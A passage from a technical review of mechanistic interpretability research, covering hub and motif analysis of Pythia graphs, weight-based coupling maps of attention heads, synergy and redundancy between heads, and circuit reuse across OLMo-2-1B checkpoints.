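The later pruning also has competing explanations. Van der Wal and colleagues used weight statistics to divide each of the ten Pythia-14M runs into five states. The states changed near steps 5,000, 38,000, 72,000 and 108,000, with little variation between seeds. The third change falls within Rocchetti's second pruning phase. With four changes and several broad phases, one match could easily be chance, but it is a reason to look for causes unrelated to induction. One candidate is saturation, a late decline in the performance of small models whose residual vectors have too few dimensions to represent a large vocabulary well. Benchmark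 accuracy dropped between steps 10,000 and 100,000 in all but the 410-million-parameter model, and it dropped most in the smallest models.

Repeating Rocchetti's analysis on the other nine seeds would show whether the phases recur. A more direct test would change when induction heads form. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated which training sequences contributed most to these heads in four small Pythia models, including Pythia-14M. Many of those sequences were highly repetitive, such as XML and LaTeX code. They then retrained the models through the period when the heads form. Ignoring the most influential sequences, at most 10 per cent of the total, delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random sequences had almost no effect. If the growth of the graph reflects induction, it should come later when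 the influential sequences are ignored and earlier when they are repeated.

### Hubs produced by layer order

Edges run only from earlier layers to later ones, so a component's layer limits how many outgoing edges it can have. Each of the six layers has five components, so a component in layer 0 can have up to 25 outgoing edges, while one in layer 5 can have none.

| Layer | Possible outgoing edges per component | Possible incoming edges per component | Pairs of components it could lie between |
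|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| 2 | 15 | 10 | 150 |
| 3 | 10 | 15 | 150 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| 5 | 0 | 25 | 0 |

If each possible edge existed with a probability of 0.2 and the components differed only by layer, those in layer 0 would have five outgoing edges on average and those in layer 4 would have one. The network would have early broadcasters, middle gatekeepers and late gatherers even without training. Rocchetti's broadcasters and most of the gatekeepers fit this pattern.

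Even if all 375 possible edges were present, the density would be only 0.43, because the formula also counts pairs within a layer and backward edges. Unless there are ties, the 95th-percentile rule labels about one node in twenty a hub at any checkpoint, whether or not those nodes stand out. With around 30 nodes, that is one or two hubs, and a tiny difference between nodes can change which ones they are.

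The embedding is a special case because it is the only way for text to enter the model. Zeroing it removes all information about the words, so a large effect on later components is expected.

Layer order can't explain everything, though. All the components in layer 0 have the same number of possible edges, yet the MLP stood out from the heads for most of training. This may be because a whole MLP layer usually writes more than a single head. Layer order also can't explain why layer 3 heads replaced some later components as gatherers, because that order is fixed and favours layer 5. That leaves learning or noise as explanations, and one text isn't enough to tell them apart.

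*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), which builds its graph from the weights of GPT-2, also finds mostly broadcasters in the first two layers and mostly receivers later. It makes one comparison to account for layer order. Linked heads were a median of five layers apart, compared with four for all pairs that could be linked.

### What a null model should hold fixed

A null model is a set of random graphs that share some properties of the real one. If a measurement on the real graph is no more extreme than on the random graphs, those shared properties are enough to explain it. The hard part is choosing which properties to keep.

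Karrer and Newman (2009) argue in *Random graph models for directed acyclic networks* that order is the defining property of most real acyclic networks. Scientific papers, for example, cite earlier papers, so citation networks have no loops. Their model preserves the order of the nodes and each node's number of incoming and outgoing edges, but otherwise connects the nodes at random. It predicted the chance of a link between two nodes surprisingly well in real networks, so order and degree alone can account for much of their structure.

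That model can't show whether hubs are unusual, because every random graph in it has the same hubs. To test whether a component's degree is unusual in Pythia-14M, one could keep the number of edges between each pair of layers and choose their endpoints at random within those layers. Heads should be compared only with other heads, since MLP layers are larger. A layer 0 head would then count as a hub only if it had more or stronger edges than a typical layer 0 head.

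Betweenness and closeness need the stricter model, because a node with many edges lies on many paths anyway. Edge weights should also be shuffled only among edges that join the same two layers. Otherwise the random graphs would lose any general tendency for nearby layers to affect each other more strongly, and the real graph would look unusual just for having it.

The choice of randomisation method can reverse a conclusion. *Exploring the randomness of Directed Acyclic Networks* (Goñi, Corominas-Murtra and colleagues, 2010) compared four ways of randomising directed acyclic graphs, using a worm's cell lineage, a network of doctoral students and advisers, and a citation network. When the randomisation kept only each node's total number of edges, the real networks generally looked more ordered than the randomised ones. When it also kept how many of those edges ran in and out, the real networks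 looked close to random, with some exceptions.

A model with random weights is another useful control, because it also shows structure that the measurement itself creates. In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) grouped the heads of GPT-2 small by how strongly their activity rose and fell together on ordinary text, then checked whether heads with the same role in the two-name circuit fell into the same group. On average, 85 per cent of the circuit's heads were in the main group for their role, compared with 70 per cent in an untrained model. A stricter measure, which also rewards keeping different roles apart, gave 0.41 for the trained model and 0.05 for the untrained one. Pythia's checkpoint at step 0 would allow the same comparison for Rocchetti's graphs.

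### Counting motifs in attribution graphs

Motif analysis counts small patterns of connection instead of ranking nodes. Biologists developed it for networks such as those that regulate genes. A common motif is the feedforward loop, in which one node affects another both directly and through a third. The five-node graph above contains none, but adding an edge from A to D would create two, one through B and one through C.

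The count matters only in comparison with random graphs. If a graph has 120 feedforward loops, and its randomised versions average 80 with a standard deviation of 10, its z-score is 4.

Researchers have applied the method to attribution graphs, which trace how a model produces its answer to one prompt. The nodes are features, patterns of activation that often have a recognisable meaning such as "Texas", and the edges estimate how strongly one feature affects another. All 99 graphs in one count had more feedforward loops than their randomised versions, with an average z-score of about 26.

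Much of that excess may come from the baseline. In the same count, loops of the form A to B to C and back to A were far rarer in the real graphs than in the randomised ones. The real graphs had none, because the network runs in one direction, so the randomised graphs must have contained some and can't have fully respected that order. If three nodes are joined by three edges with random directions, six of the eight possible arrangements are feedforward loops and two are cycles. If the edges must follow a fixed order of the nodes, the result is always a feedforward loop. Order alone therefore raises the expected number of feedforward loops by a third, even in an untrained model.

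These graphs come from finished models, so the counts can't show when the loops formed. Rocchetti's graphs cover training but would suit motif counting poorly. Their edges include indirect effects, so a chain from A to B to C tends to gain an edge from A to C and count as a feedforward loop. Counting motifs across checkpoints would require edges that measure only direct effects, random comparison graphs that keep the layer order, and a correction for graph size, since the raw z-scores in the 99 graphs rose steeply with the number of edges.

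## A map of connections read from the weights

Rocchetti's graphs depended on one passage of text, but a component's weights determine which directions of the residual stream it reads and writes, whatever the text. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Richard Zhe Wang used weights to measure how closely each component's output matches what later components read, in seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. During training, most pairs of attention heads first became more closely matched than expected by chance, and many pairs later became less closely matched. In the finished models, copying a repeated passage depended on many heads besides the obvious induction heads.

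### Three ways to influence a later head

One head can influence a later head's queries, keys or values, which Elhage and colleagues call query, key and value composition. In the induction circuit, the previous-token head affects the induction head's keys. In the two-name circuit, S-inhibition heads affect the name movers' queries, while duplicate-token heads affect the S-inhibition heads' values.

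With value composition, the later head copies what the earlier one wrote, so the two act like a single head. If both attend to the previous token, together they copy from two tokens back.

Query and key composition both come from the formula for attention. Before scaling, a head's score for attending from position i to position j is xᵢᵀMxⱼ, where x is the residual vector and M combines the head's query and key weights. If an earlier head contributed w to each vector and everything else contributed r, the score is

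(rᵢ + wᵢ)ᵀM(rⱼ + wⱼ) = rᵢᵀMrⱼ + rᵢᵀMwⱼ + wᵢᵀMrⱼ + wᵢᵀMwⱼ

The second term is key composition and the third is query composition. In the fourth, the earlier head affects both the key and the query. Richard Wang leaves this term out of the map because its normalised strength can't exceed that of either one-sided term.

### The coupling coefficient

The map gives each pair of components a coupling coefficient:

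C = ‖RW‖ ÷ (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

W is the earlier component's writing matrix, R is the later component's reading matrix, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score C runs from 0 to 1. Elhage and colleagues introduced it for pairs of heads, and Richard Wang extended it to MLP neurons, the embeddings and the output layer.

An MLP neuron reads from one direction and writes to one direction. For two neurons, C is therefore the absolute cosine of the angle between the first neuron's write vector and the second's read vector.

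In GPT-2 small, these vectors have 768 dimensions. The squared components of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so a randomly oriented vector has an average squared component of 1/768, or 0.0013, along any given direction. In general, the chance level of C² is 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. The example pair has a C of 0.5, compared with a typical chance value of about 0.036, so its C² is 192 times the chance level.

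GPT-2 small has about 623 million pairs of neurons in which one could affect the other. Random directions would give about 14 pairs with a C above 0.2, but the trained model has 140,927.

A head in GPT-2 small reads and writes up to 64 directions. For a pair of heads, C² is a weighted average of squared cosines:

C² = Σ pₖqₗ cos²θₖₗ

Here pₖ is the share of the reader's squared weight on direction k, qₗ is the writer's share on direction l, and θₖₗ is the angle between them. If both heads divide their weight equally between the same two perpendicular directions, C² is 0.5. If both use all 768 directions equally, C² is 1/768, the same as chance, even though the reader receives everything the writer sends. C therefore measures how selectively two components match, not how much information could pass between them.

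The chance level for heads is also 1/d, but the spread around it varies between pairs, so Richard Wang converts each C² into a z-score, the number of standard deviations from chance. Pairs at 2 or above count as super-coupled, and pairs at −2 or below as avoidant. In an avoidant pair, the later head mostly reads directions that the earlier one hardly writes to.

These labels reflect statistical significance more than strength. For heads L4H7 and L8H10 in GPT-2 small, zero overlap would give a z-score of −36. One standard deviation is therefore 1/36 of the chance level, and this pair would count as super-coupled with a C² only 6 per cent above chance. Its actual z-score of 15.7 means its C² is 44 per cent above chance.

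### Coupling first, avoidance later

The table gives the percentage of head pairs above chance, followed by the percentage below it, at six checkpoints of Pythia-160m.

| Training step | Key composition | Query composition | Value composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 |
| 1,000 | 61 / 0 | 73 / 0 | 15 / 7 |
| 4,000 | 48 / 17 | 66 / 8 | 22 / 45 |
| 16,000 | 58 / 22 | 71 / 15 | 25 / 56 |
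| 64,000 | 52 / 26 | 68 / 15 | 25 / 60 |
| 143,000 | 50 / 27 | 65 / 16 | 21 / 63 |

Coupling was at chance in the untrained model, as it was in a randomly initialised GPT-2. By step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens, most key and query pairs were coupled above chance and almost none were below. The shares above chance were higher in Pythia-2.8B at that step, at 79 per cent of key pairs and 84 per cent of query pairs. Its coupling before training is unknown because the public files for step 0 contain the final weights.

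Most avoidance appeared after step 1,000. In Pythia-160m, avoidant pairs were common by step 4,000 and kept increasing, though query composition changed little after step 16,000. In Pythia-2.8B, the avoidant share for value composition was only 9 per cent at step 4,000 but reached 50 per cent by the end of training.

Earlier work showed signs of this pattern. Elhage and colleagues noticed in 2021 that most heads in a small model composed less than random matrices would, although a bug made their diagram show less composition than there was. In another small model, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) found that the induction heads' key composition with other first-layer heads fell in later stages of training.

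It is unclear why coupling starts out so broad. Early training may strengthen the same few directions in most heads before those heads specialise. Avoidance could be a by-product of specialisation, since two heads that come to use different directions will score below chance even if nothing in training pushes them apart.

With only steps 0 and 1,000 to compare, Richard Wang can't tell whether the connections form before the skills that use them. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* used more frequent checkpoints of Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m to follow key composition between the eventual previous-token head and the induction heads. The composition stayed at its starting level for the first 0.5 billion tokens, then rose as the induction heads formed, so this connection seems to form along with the skill.

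### From pairs of heads to communities

Almost half of the head pairs in GPT-2 small are coupled above chance, so chance is too weak a standard for drawing a useful graph. Richard Wang instead compares each pair with others that have the same type of composition and are the same number of layers apart:

z = (C − median) ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median distance from the median, and the constant makes the denominator match the standard deviation of a bell curve. If the median is 0.040 and the MAD is 0.002, a pair with a C of 0.052 scores about 4. The strongest pairs would inflate an ordinary mean and standard deviation, which would lower their own scores and remove 61 per cent of the edges. After a correction meant to keep false discoveries below 5 per cent, 1,051 of 28,512 possible edges remain.

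The Louvain algorithm then sorts the heads into communities by searching for a division with high modularity, which is the share of link weight inside communities minus the share expected if the links were random. It found five communities of 19 to 38 heads, with a modularity of 0.283. Ten runs with different random seeds gave similar communities.

Modularity alone is weak evidence that these communities are real. An algorithm that maximises modularity will find groups even in a random graph, and a random graph with this many nodes and links would score roughly as high. Richard Wang doesn't report a comparison with such a graph.

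The positions of known heads are better evidence. One community of 30 heads contained all five recognised induction heads and two of the three name movers in every run. The previous-token head L4H11 had the strongest key composition with each induction head. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* also ranked L4H11 first for the three induction heads it tested in GPT-2, and found an equivalent head in Pythia-410m.

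The choice of score still matters. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) object that C gives too much weight to a few dominant directions. Their alternative counts all of a head's directions equally and showed the known connections between heads in the two-name circuit more clearly. The two scores agree well across all pairs in GPT-2 small, but hardly at all among the top 3 per cent on either score. Richard Wang's graph keeps just under 4 per cent of possible edges, so another score could produce different communities.

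### Thirty heads or five

To test the community of 30, Richard Wang ran GPT-2 small on 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. Its loss was 12.61 nats on the first block and 0.21 on the copy. The difference of 12.40 nats, the induction gain, measures how much copying lowers the loss. Wang then replaced the outputs of various sets of heads with their averages.

| Heads ablated | Number | Gain removed (%) | Median for random sets (%) |
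|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised induction heads | 5 | 60.8 | 0.5 |
| Previous-token head L4H11 | 1 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Other community heads | 24 | 13.5 | 5.6 |
| Community without the five | 25 | 72.9 | 2.8 |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7 | 1.9 |

Removing L4H11 alone has little effect, and removing the other 24 heads has an effect within the range produced by removing random sets of heads. Removing all 25 together eliminates 72.9 per cent of the gain. Apparently, L4H11 and some of the other 24 can perform the same function, so the model loses most of the gain only when L4H11 and those heads are all removed.

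The effects of separately removing the five induction heads and the other 25 heads add up to 134 per cent, more than the effect of removing the whole community. This would happen if the induction heads depend on information from the other 25, because removing either group would disrupt the same computation.

A list of obvious heads can leave out much of what supports a skill. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows this for the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model put a backup head above another head only 60 per cent of the time, little better than chance. Repeating the ranking with the main name movers already removed raised this to 94 per cent.

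Some of the less obvious heads may be weaker induction heads. Richard Wang picked the top five in every model, whatever its size. In GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads, removing those five eliminated only 4.7 per cent of the gain, while removing a community of 47 heads eliminated 93.4 per cent.

The choice of measure also affects how concentrated the skill appears. With its five induction heads removed, GPT-2 small has a loss of 7.65 nats on the copy, so it typically gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 2,000. Measured by accuracy, the skill might appear almost gone, even though 39 per cent of the gain remains. This could be one reason Xu, who measured accuracy, found that three heads accounted for nearly all the skill in Pythia 1B.

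The results in other models are less clear. In Pythia-2.8B, the community carries 97.1 per cent of the gain, but it contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, so this does little to locate the skill. In GPT-Neo-125M, random sets of heads of the same size removed 63.5 per cent of the gain, or 97.1 per cent when they also matched the community's layers.

### Two directions and most of induction

Copying can depend on many heads and still need only a few directions in the residual stream. Richard Wang looked for the directions that all the heads, together with the embeddings and output layer, use most. From the top ten, he chose the two most strongly tied to position relative to token identity. He then deleted them from the residual stream before every layer and before the output:

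x′ = x − VVᵀx

The columns of V are the two directions.

| Model | Induction gain removed (%) | Rise in loss on ordinary text (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 82.5 | 3.4 |
| GPT-2 Large | 81.8 | 1.3 |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8 | 8.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9 | 9.7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5 | 8.6 |

Deleting two random directions removed at most 3 per cent of the gain and raised the loss on ordinary text by at most 0.2 nats.

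In GPT-2 small, the damage is fairly specific to copying. Loss on the first random block rose only from 12.56 to 12.84, while loss on the copy rose from 0.25 to 11.89. But GPT-2 small's loss on ordinary text also rose by 1.6 nats, which typically makes the right token about five times less likely. In the Pythia models, the right token becomes thousands of times less likely. These two directions are necessary for induction, but also for most of what the Pythia models do.

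Deleting the two directions along which ordinary activations vary most had a similar effect in five of the six models, removing between 78 and 89 per cent of the gain. In Pythia-160m it removed only 42 per cent, so the choice of directions mattered more there. The Pythia experiments used activations to estimate which directions encode position, so they didn't rely on weights alone.

### How many heads can share a narrow channel

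Information stays in the residual stream after a head reads it, so a hundred later heads can read the same value along one direction. That direction can also hold different values at different token positions. Some messages need only a single number, such as one indicating which of two names to ignore.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found such a channel in GPT-2 small. The plain coupling score didn't reliably rank known pairs of heads above random ones, so they split each head's matrix into single directions. Most of an S-inhibition head's connection to a name mover ran through one or two of these directions. Changing the value along one direction switched which name the name mover avoided, whatever the names were.

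Heads with the same function can use the same channel. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) reports that previous-token heads and induction heads share a small set of directions. Swapping query-key matrices between induction heads hardly reduced the probability of the right answer, but removing the shared directions sharply changed copying accuracy.

Heads that write to the same narrow channel can interfere with each other because their outputs add up. If one head writes 2 along a direction and another writes −1, later heads read 1 and can't recover the separate values from that direction alone. Merullo and colleagues found that GPT-2 recalls items from a list less reliably as the list gets longer, and attributed this partly to crowding in the few dimensions that track the items' positions.

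A model can therefore have several heads that can replace one another and still depend on a few directions that they all use. Counting critical heads would miss this concentration.

### Possible channels and actual use

A high coupling coefficient means only that information could pass between two components. If the later head attends mostly to the first token, for example, it may copy nothing from the position where the earlier head wrote.

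There is some evidence that alignment in the weights predicts real effects. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) changed the activations of a few important neurons in four models and measured how later components' contributions responded. The response tended to be stronger where the weights were more closely aligned, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. But alignment didn't show whether a later component reinforced or opposed the signal.

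Richard Wang's training results cover only coupling, and all the ablations and deletions used finished models, so it is unknown whether the 25 less obvious heads in GPT-2's community supported copying from the start or took on that role later in training.

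## Synergy and redundancy between attention heads

Richard Wang's map shows which heads could pass information to each other, but not whether two heads, when processing actual text, jointly carry information that neither carries alone. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, estimated this joint information for every pair of heads in several finished models and at successive checkpoints of Pythia-1B. During training, the heads that scored highest for joint information came to be those in the middle layers. Damaging such heads in finished models did more harm than damaging others, but flaws in the score make it hard to say what changed during training.

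### Copies and exclusive-or

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, and we want to predict Y. If Y is the exclusive-or of the flips (1 when they differ, 0 when they match), neither flip alone gives any information about Y, but the two together determine it. That bit of information is synergistic. If X₁, X₂ and Y are all copies of a single flip, either X₁ or X₂ is enough to predict Y, and the bit is redundant. If Y is a copy of X₁ and X₂ is independent of both, the bit is unique to X₁.

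Partial information decomposition splits mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, into these parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergistic

I(X₁; Y) = redundant + unique₁

I(X₂; Y) = redundant + unique₂

We can estimate the left-hand sides from data, but the three equations have four unknowns, so we have to define one part separately. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe a common choice, which sets the redundant part to the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y). Under this definition, the whole bit is synergistic for exclusive-or, where both values are 0, and redundant for the copies, where both are 1.

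If Y lists both flips, each flip supplies its own separate bit, yet the rule yields one redundant bit, one synergistic bit and no unique information. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the rule can indicate redundancy between unrelated sources.

### A rank for every head

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues gave each model 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories that ranged from correcting grammar to writing about emotions. The model generated 100 tokens in response to each prompt. At every token, the researchers recorded the length of each head's output vector, which gave a series of 100 numbers for each head on each prompt.

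For each pair of heads, they estimated how much information the two current lengths give about the two lengths at the next token. At each of the two tokens, this information can be redundant, synergistic, unique to the first head or unique to the second, which makes 16 combinations. This extension is called integrated information decomposition. They kept only two combinations, counting information that is synergistic at both tokens as the pair's synergy and information that is redundant at both as its redundancy.

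They then averaged these values for each head over all the pairs that include it. Pythia-1B's 128 heads form 8,128 pairs, so each average covers 127 pairs. A head's final score is its rank for synergy minus its rank for redundancy. If 128 is the highest rank, a head with rank 110 for synergy and rank 30 for redundancy scores 80.

The middle layers had the highest average scores in models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and in DeepSeek V2 Lite, a mixture-of-experts model in which the researchers measured experts instead of heads. They call the middle layers a synergistic core and the early and late layers a redundant periphery. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous Functional Differentiation in Large Language Models*, used nearly the same method and found a similar band in layers 11 to 23 of Qwen3-8B.

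### Pythia-1B during training

The transformer architecture alone does not seem to produce this layout. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found that the scores looked random across layers at the earliest checkpoints of Pythia-1B. As training continued, an inverted U with its peak in the middle layers gradually formed and stabilised.

So training produces the pattern, at least in this run. But the curve is based on relative ranks, so it would look the same whether synergy rose in the middle layers or redundancy rose at the two ends. It also can't show whether the model as a whole carries more joint information after training.

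Each checkpoint generated its own responses, so the text also changed between checkpoints. An untrained model produces random tokens, and small, partly trained models often repeat themselves. Running every checkpoint on the same text would show how much of the change comes from the model rather than the text.

Attention sinks could also contribute, since more than half of Pythia 1B's heads become first-token heads during training and many of those write very little. Mutual information ignores scale, so a head whose output norm varies between 0.01 and 0.02 can score as high as one whose norm varies between 1 and 2. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues didn't separate nearly idle heads from active ones.

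Riedl and Rosas suggest that synergy might develop late because gradient descent has almost no signal to follow until several weights work together. In exclusive-or, for example, neither input alone helps to predict the answer. Redundant information, by contrast, gives a useful signal immediately. They also conjecture that a shift from redundancy to synergy underlies grokking, in which a network suddenly generalises long after it has memorised its training examples. Pythia-1B's inverted U doesn't test this conjecture, because it shows where synergy is relatively high, not when the total rises.

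### Two networks of the same heads

The pairwise values also define two networks on the same heads, one weighted by synergy and the other by redundancy. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compared them by global efficiency and modularity, which describe a whole network, unlike the centrality measures that Rocchetti used to rank single nodes. Zhang and colleagues give the formulas. Global efficiency is

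E = Σ (1 ÷ lᵢⱼ) ÷ (N(N − 1))

where N is the number of heads, lᵢⱼ is the length of the shortest path between heads i and j, and the sum covers every ordered pair. A link with weight w has a length of 1/w, so strong links are short. Modularity, the extra link weight inside groups compared with random links, is

Q = (1 ÷ 2m) Σ (wᵢⱼ − dᵢdⱼ ÷ 2m)

where m is the total weight of the links, dᵢ is the weight of all links at head i, and the sum covers heads in the same group.

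Four heads can be connected as two separate pairs, each joined by a link of weight 1, or by all six possible links, each of weight 1/3. Both networks have an efficiency of 0.33, but modularity is 0.5 for the separate pairs and 0 for the fully connected network. Doubling every weight in either network doubles its efficiency and leaves its modularity unchanged.

In every model tested, the synergy network had higher efficiency than the redundancy network, but lower modularity. The efficiency result is hard to interpret because the synergy values could simply be larger on average, and neither paper describes equalising the average weights.

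Modularity doesn't have that problem, but redundancy behaves much like correlation. If heads A and B nearly duplicate each other, and so do B and C, then A and C will also be similar. Redundant heads therefore tend to form clusters regardless of what they compute.

### The comparison with brains

The method comes from neuroscience. Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2022), in *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition*, used brain scans to separate the interactions between regions into redundancy and synergy. Redundancy was highest in the regions for sensation and movement, while synergy was highest in the association cortex, which combines information from elsewhere. Human brains relied more on synergy than those of other primates, and the high-synergy regions had expanded most in human evolution.

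In both the brain and language models, redundancy dominates near input and output, synergy dominates between them, and the synergistic and redundant networks differ in efficiency and modularity in the same way. In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2024) suggest that higher cortical regions need synergy to integrate information from many sources and reuse it in new settings. The middle layers of language models could have a similar function.

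But Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues followed Luppi and colleagues' procedure, so some of the match between brains and models may come from the measure. If redundancy tends to form clusters in any data, we learn little about brains or models by finding clusters in both. Comparing the models with systems that have inputs, outputs and many intermediate steps, but no obvious intelligence, would help show how much of the match comes from the measure.

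Brains also don't divide neatly into a redundant periphery and a synergistic core. *Distributed representations of prediction error signals across the cortical hierarchy are synergistic* reports synergy even at lower stages of the auditory cortex, in recordings from five marmosets that heard unexpected sounds. In a simulation, synergy between auditory and frontal regions required strong long-distance connections in both directions. A transformer has no backward connections within a single forward pass, so similar scores in brains and transformers needn't reflect similar mechanisms.

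### Damaging the high-ranked heads

To find out whether the high-scoring heads matter, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues switched heads off in finished models, starting with the most synergistic. They measured how far each ablation changed the model's next-token probabilities:

D = Σ p(x) log [p(x) ÷ q(x)]

Here p(x) is the intact model's probability for token x and q(x) is the damaged model's. If the intact model gives two tokens 80 and 20 per cent and the damaged model gives them 50 per cent each, D is 0.19 nats. Both models read text generated by the intact one, so an early difference in their predictions couldn't lead them to read different text later.

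In all four models tested, removing heads in order of synergy changed the output more than removing them in random order (five trials). However, D measures only how much the output changes, so a model that switched to equally good wording would also have a high D.

A second experiment measured accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. The researchers added random noise to the query and output weights of the 25 per cent most synergistic heads, the 25 per cent most redundant or a random set. Accuracy fell most with noise in the synergistic heads and least with noise in the redundant ones.

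These controls show that the harm depends on which quarter of the heads is damaged. They don't separate the effect of synergy from that of depth, because the synergistic heads lie mostly in the middle layers and the random ones come from the whole model. Xu's induction experiments avoided this problem by removing random heads from the same layers. The same control here would show whether a head's synergy score predicts its importance within a layer.

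### Training only half the heads

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B further while updating only half of its attention heads, again the most synergistic, the most redundant or a random half. With reinforcement learning, which rewards correct solutions, updating the synergistic half gave the best results on MATH. Over five runs of each kind, its average advantage was about 1.4 standard deviations over the random half and 5 over the redundant half. With supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce worked solutions, the three choices did equally well.

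They reported the best late checkpoint of each reinforcement-learning run, chosen by its score on the same benchmark. This inflates the scores of all three groups, so it probably doesn't explain the gap between them.

The result is evidence about which heads in a finished model are useful to adjust for mathematics. It doesn't show that synergistic heads drive learning during pre-training, when the layout is still forming. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that similar effects might occur then, but they lacked the computing power to test this.

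### Synergy without interaction

The score can also be high for heads that don't interact. Suppose two heads never influence each other, and each one's output length carries one bit about its own next value. Under the formula that Zhang and colleagues print, the pair has two bits of lasting synergy and no lasting redundancy, with negative values elsewhere to balance the total. A group of heads that vary independently could therefore look like a synergistic core.

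A simple test of this would be to pair a head's series from one prompt with another head's series from a different prompt, which removes any interaction between the heads but keeps the pattern within each series. Any synergy that remained would come from the measure.

Noise causes a similar problem. *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems* (Liardi, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the relationship between two sources and a target stays fixed and only the noise changes. With a noise variance of 1, synergy is 0.78 nats and redundancy is 0.61 nats. With a variance of 100, synergy falls to 0.018 nats and redundancy to 0.051 nats, so redundancy becomes the larger of the two. Heads in the middle layers could therefore rank as more synergistic just because their output lengths are easier to predict from one token to the next.

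Liardi and colleagues propose comparing each result with random systems that have the same total information. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues don't report this correction. Each prompt also supplies only 99 token-to-token steps, and Riedl and Rosas warn that small samples tend to inflate synergy.

The length of a head's output is also a coarse summary, because a head that writes "Mary" at one token and "John" at the next could produce vectors of equal length, and the measure would show no change. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and also note that they left out MLP layers.

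### Groups larger than two

Analysing attention heads in pairs can miss information that three or more heads hold only jointly. For example, any two of three fair coin flips reveal nothing about whether the total number of tails is odd. A pairwise analysis would therefore find no synergy, although the three flips together determine the answer.

Such cases may be common. In *Statistical Dark Matter*, Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2026) showed that random systems become dominated by synergy as they grow. With eight jointly Gaussian variables, they needed more than a thousand random draws to find one system dominated by redundancy. Models that include only pairwise interactions underestimated the synergy. Liardi and colleagues caution that evolution or other pressures could make real systems more redundant than random ones.

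*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) applies a different measure to triples of heads. Every triple it measured in early layers was redundant, which agrees with a redundant periphery but doesn't test the middle layers.

Riedl and Rosas defend information decomposition mainly as a way to make claims precise. Mutual information alone can't distinguish two heads that duplicate each other from two that complement each other. Researchers also use "synergy" to mean several different things, and a formal definition can ensure that they are discussing the same quantity. A full decomposition is impractical for six or more variables, so researchers have to simplify it.

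Rosas is also an author of the study of the synergistic core, and the defence openly acknowledges the method's limits. Its guidelines describe rankings based on pairs as "Blind to high-order; needs null" and call for ablations to support causal claims. They also recommend trying a second definition of redundancy and another time lag, and checking that the method gives the right answer for known cases such as exclusive-or.

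### A band of layers

Zhang and colleagues conclude from their own ablations that a few critical nodes determine a model's performance. But they removed heads cumulatively, and the drop of up to 400 per cent that they report can't be a fall in accuracy. Their band also depended on the task, with high- and low-synergy heads separating on hard science questions but not on easy ones. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, by contrast, found the core with mostly simple prompts.

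Middle layers also behave distinctively when studied with other methods. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes work by Gurnee and colleagues, who identified a band of middle layers in which MLPs amplify certain directions that represent concepts and some heads carry them between positions. This supports a division of labour between layers but does not show that synergy explains it.

A band of layers contains many more heads than a circuit. The middle six of Pythia-1B's 16 layers contain 48 heads, while Xu's final induction circuit in that model has three. The scores could stay the same even if heads within the band exchanged roles, and a skill could come to depend on one of those heads without changing the shape of the curve.

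## Checks on circuits found at successive checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B

Most of the circuits described so far come from scores averaged over many examples, so a circuit can include a component that matters greatly for some examples and not at all for others. Li and Subramani tested how often the same components recur across examples, and whether they matter more for their own task than for others. In five finished models, the same attention heads and MLP layers recurred across examples but mattered about equally for unrelated tasks. In OLMo-2-1B, recurrence was highest within the first 32 billion training tokens and then fell.

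### Reuse and necessity

The six tasks are two-digit addition, Boolean logic ("true and (false or true)"), the two-name task, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object in a short passage, and the easy and challenge sets of ARC, a collection of science exam questions. For each example, Li and Subramani rank the model's components with EAP-IG or relevance patching and list the top 10 per cent. A task's circuit is the set of components that appear in at least a chosen share of that task's lists. Reuse is the share of an example's list that belongs to the task's circuit, averaged over examples.

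Suppose there are 20 examples, with ten components in each list. Components A, B and C appear in all 20 lists, D in 19, E in 18 and the rest in far fewer. At the 95 per cent level, a component has to appear in at least 19 lists, so the circuit is {A, B, C, D}. Nineteen lists contain all four of these and one contains three, which gives

reuse = (19 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.3) ÷ 20 = 39.5 per cent

At the 90 per cent level, E joins the circuit and reuse rises to 48.5 per cent.

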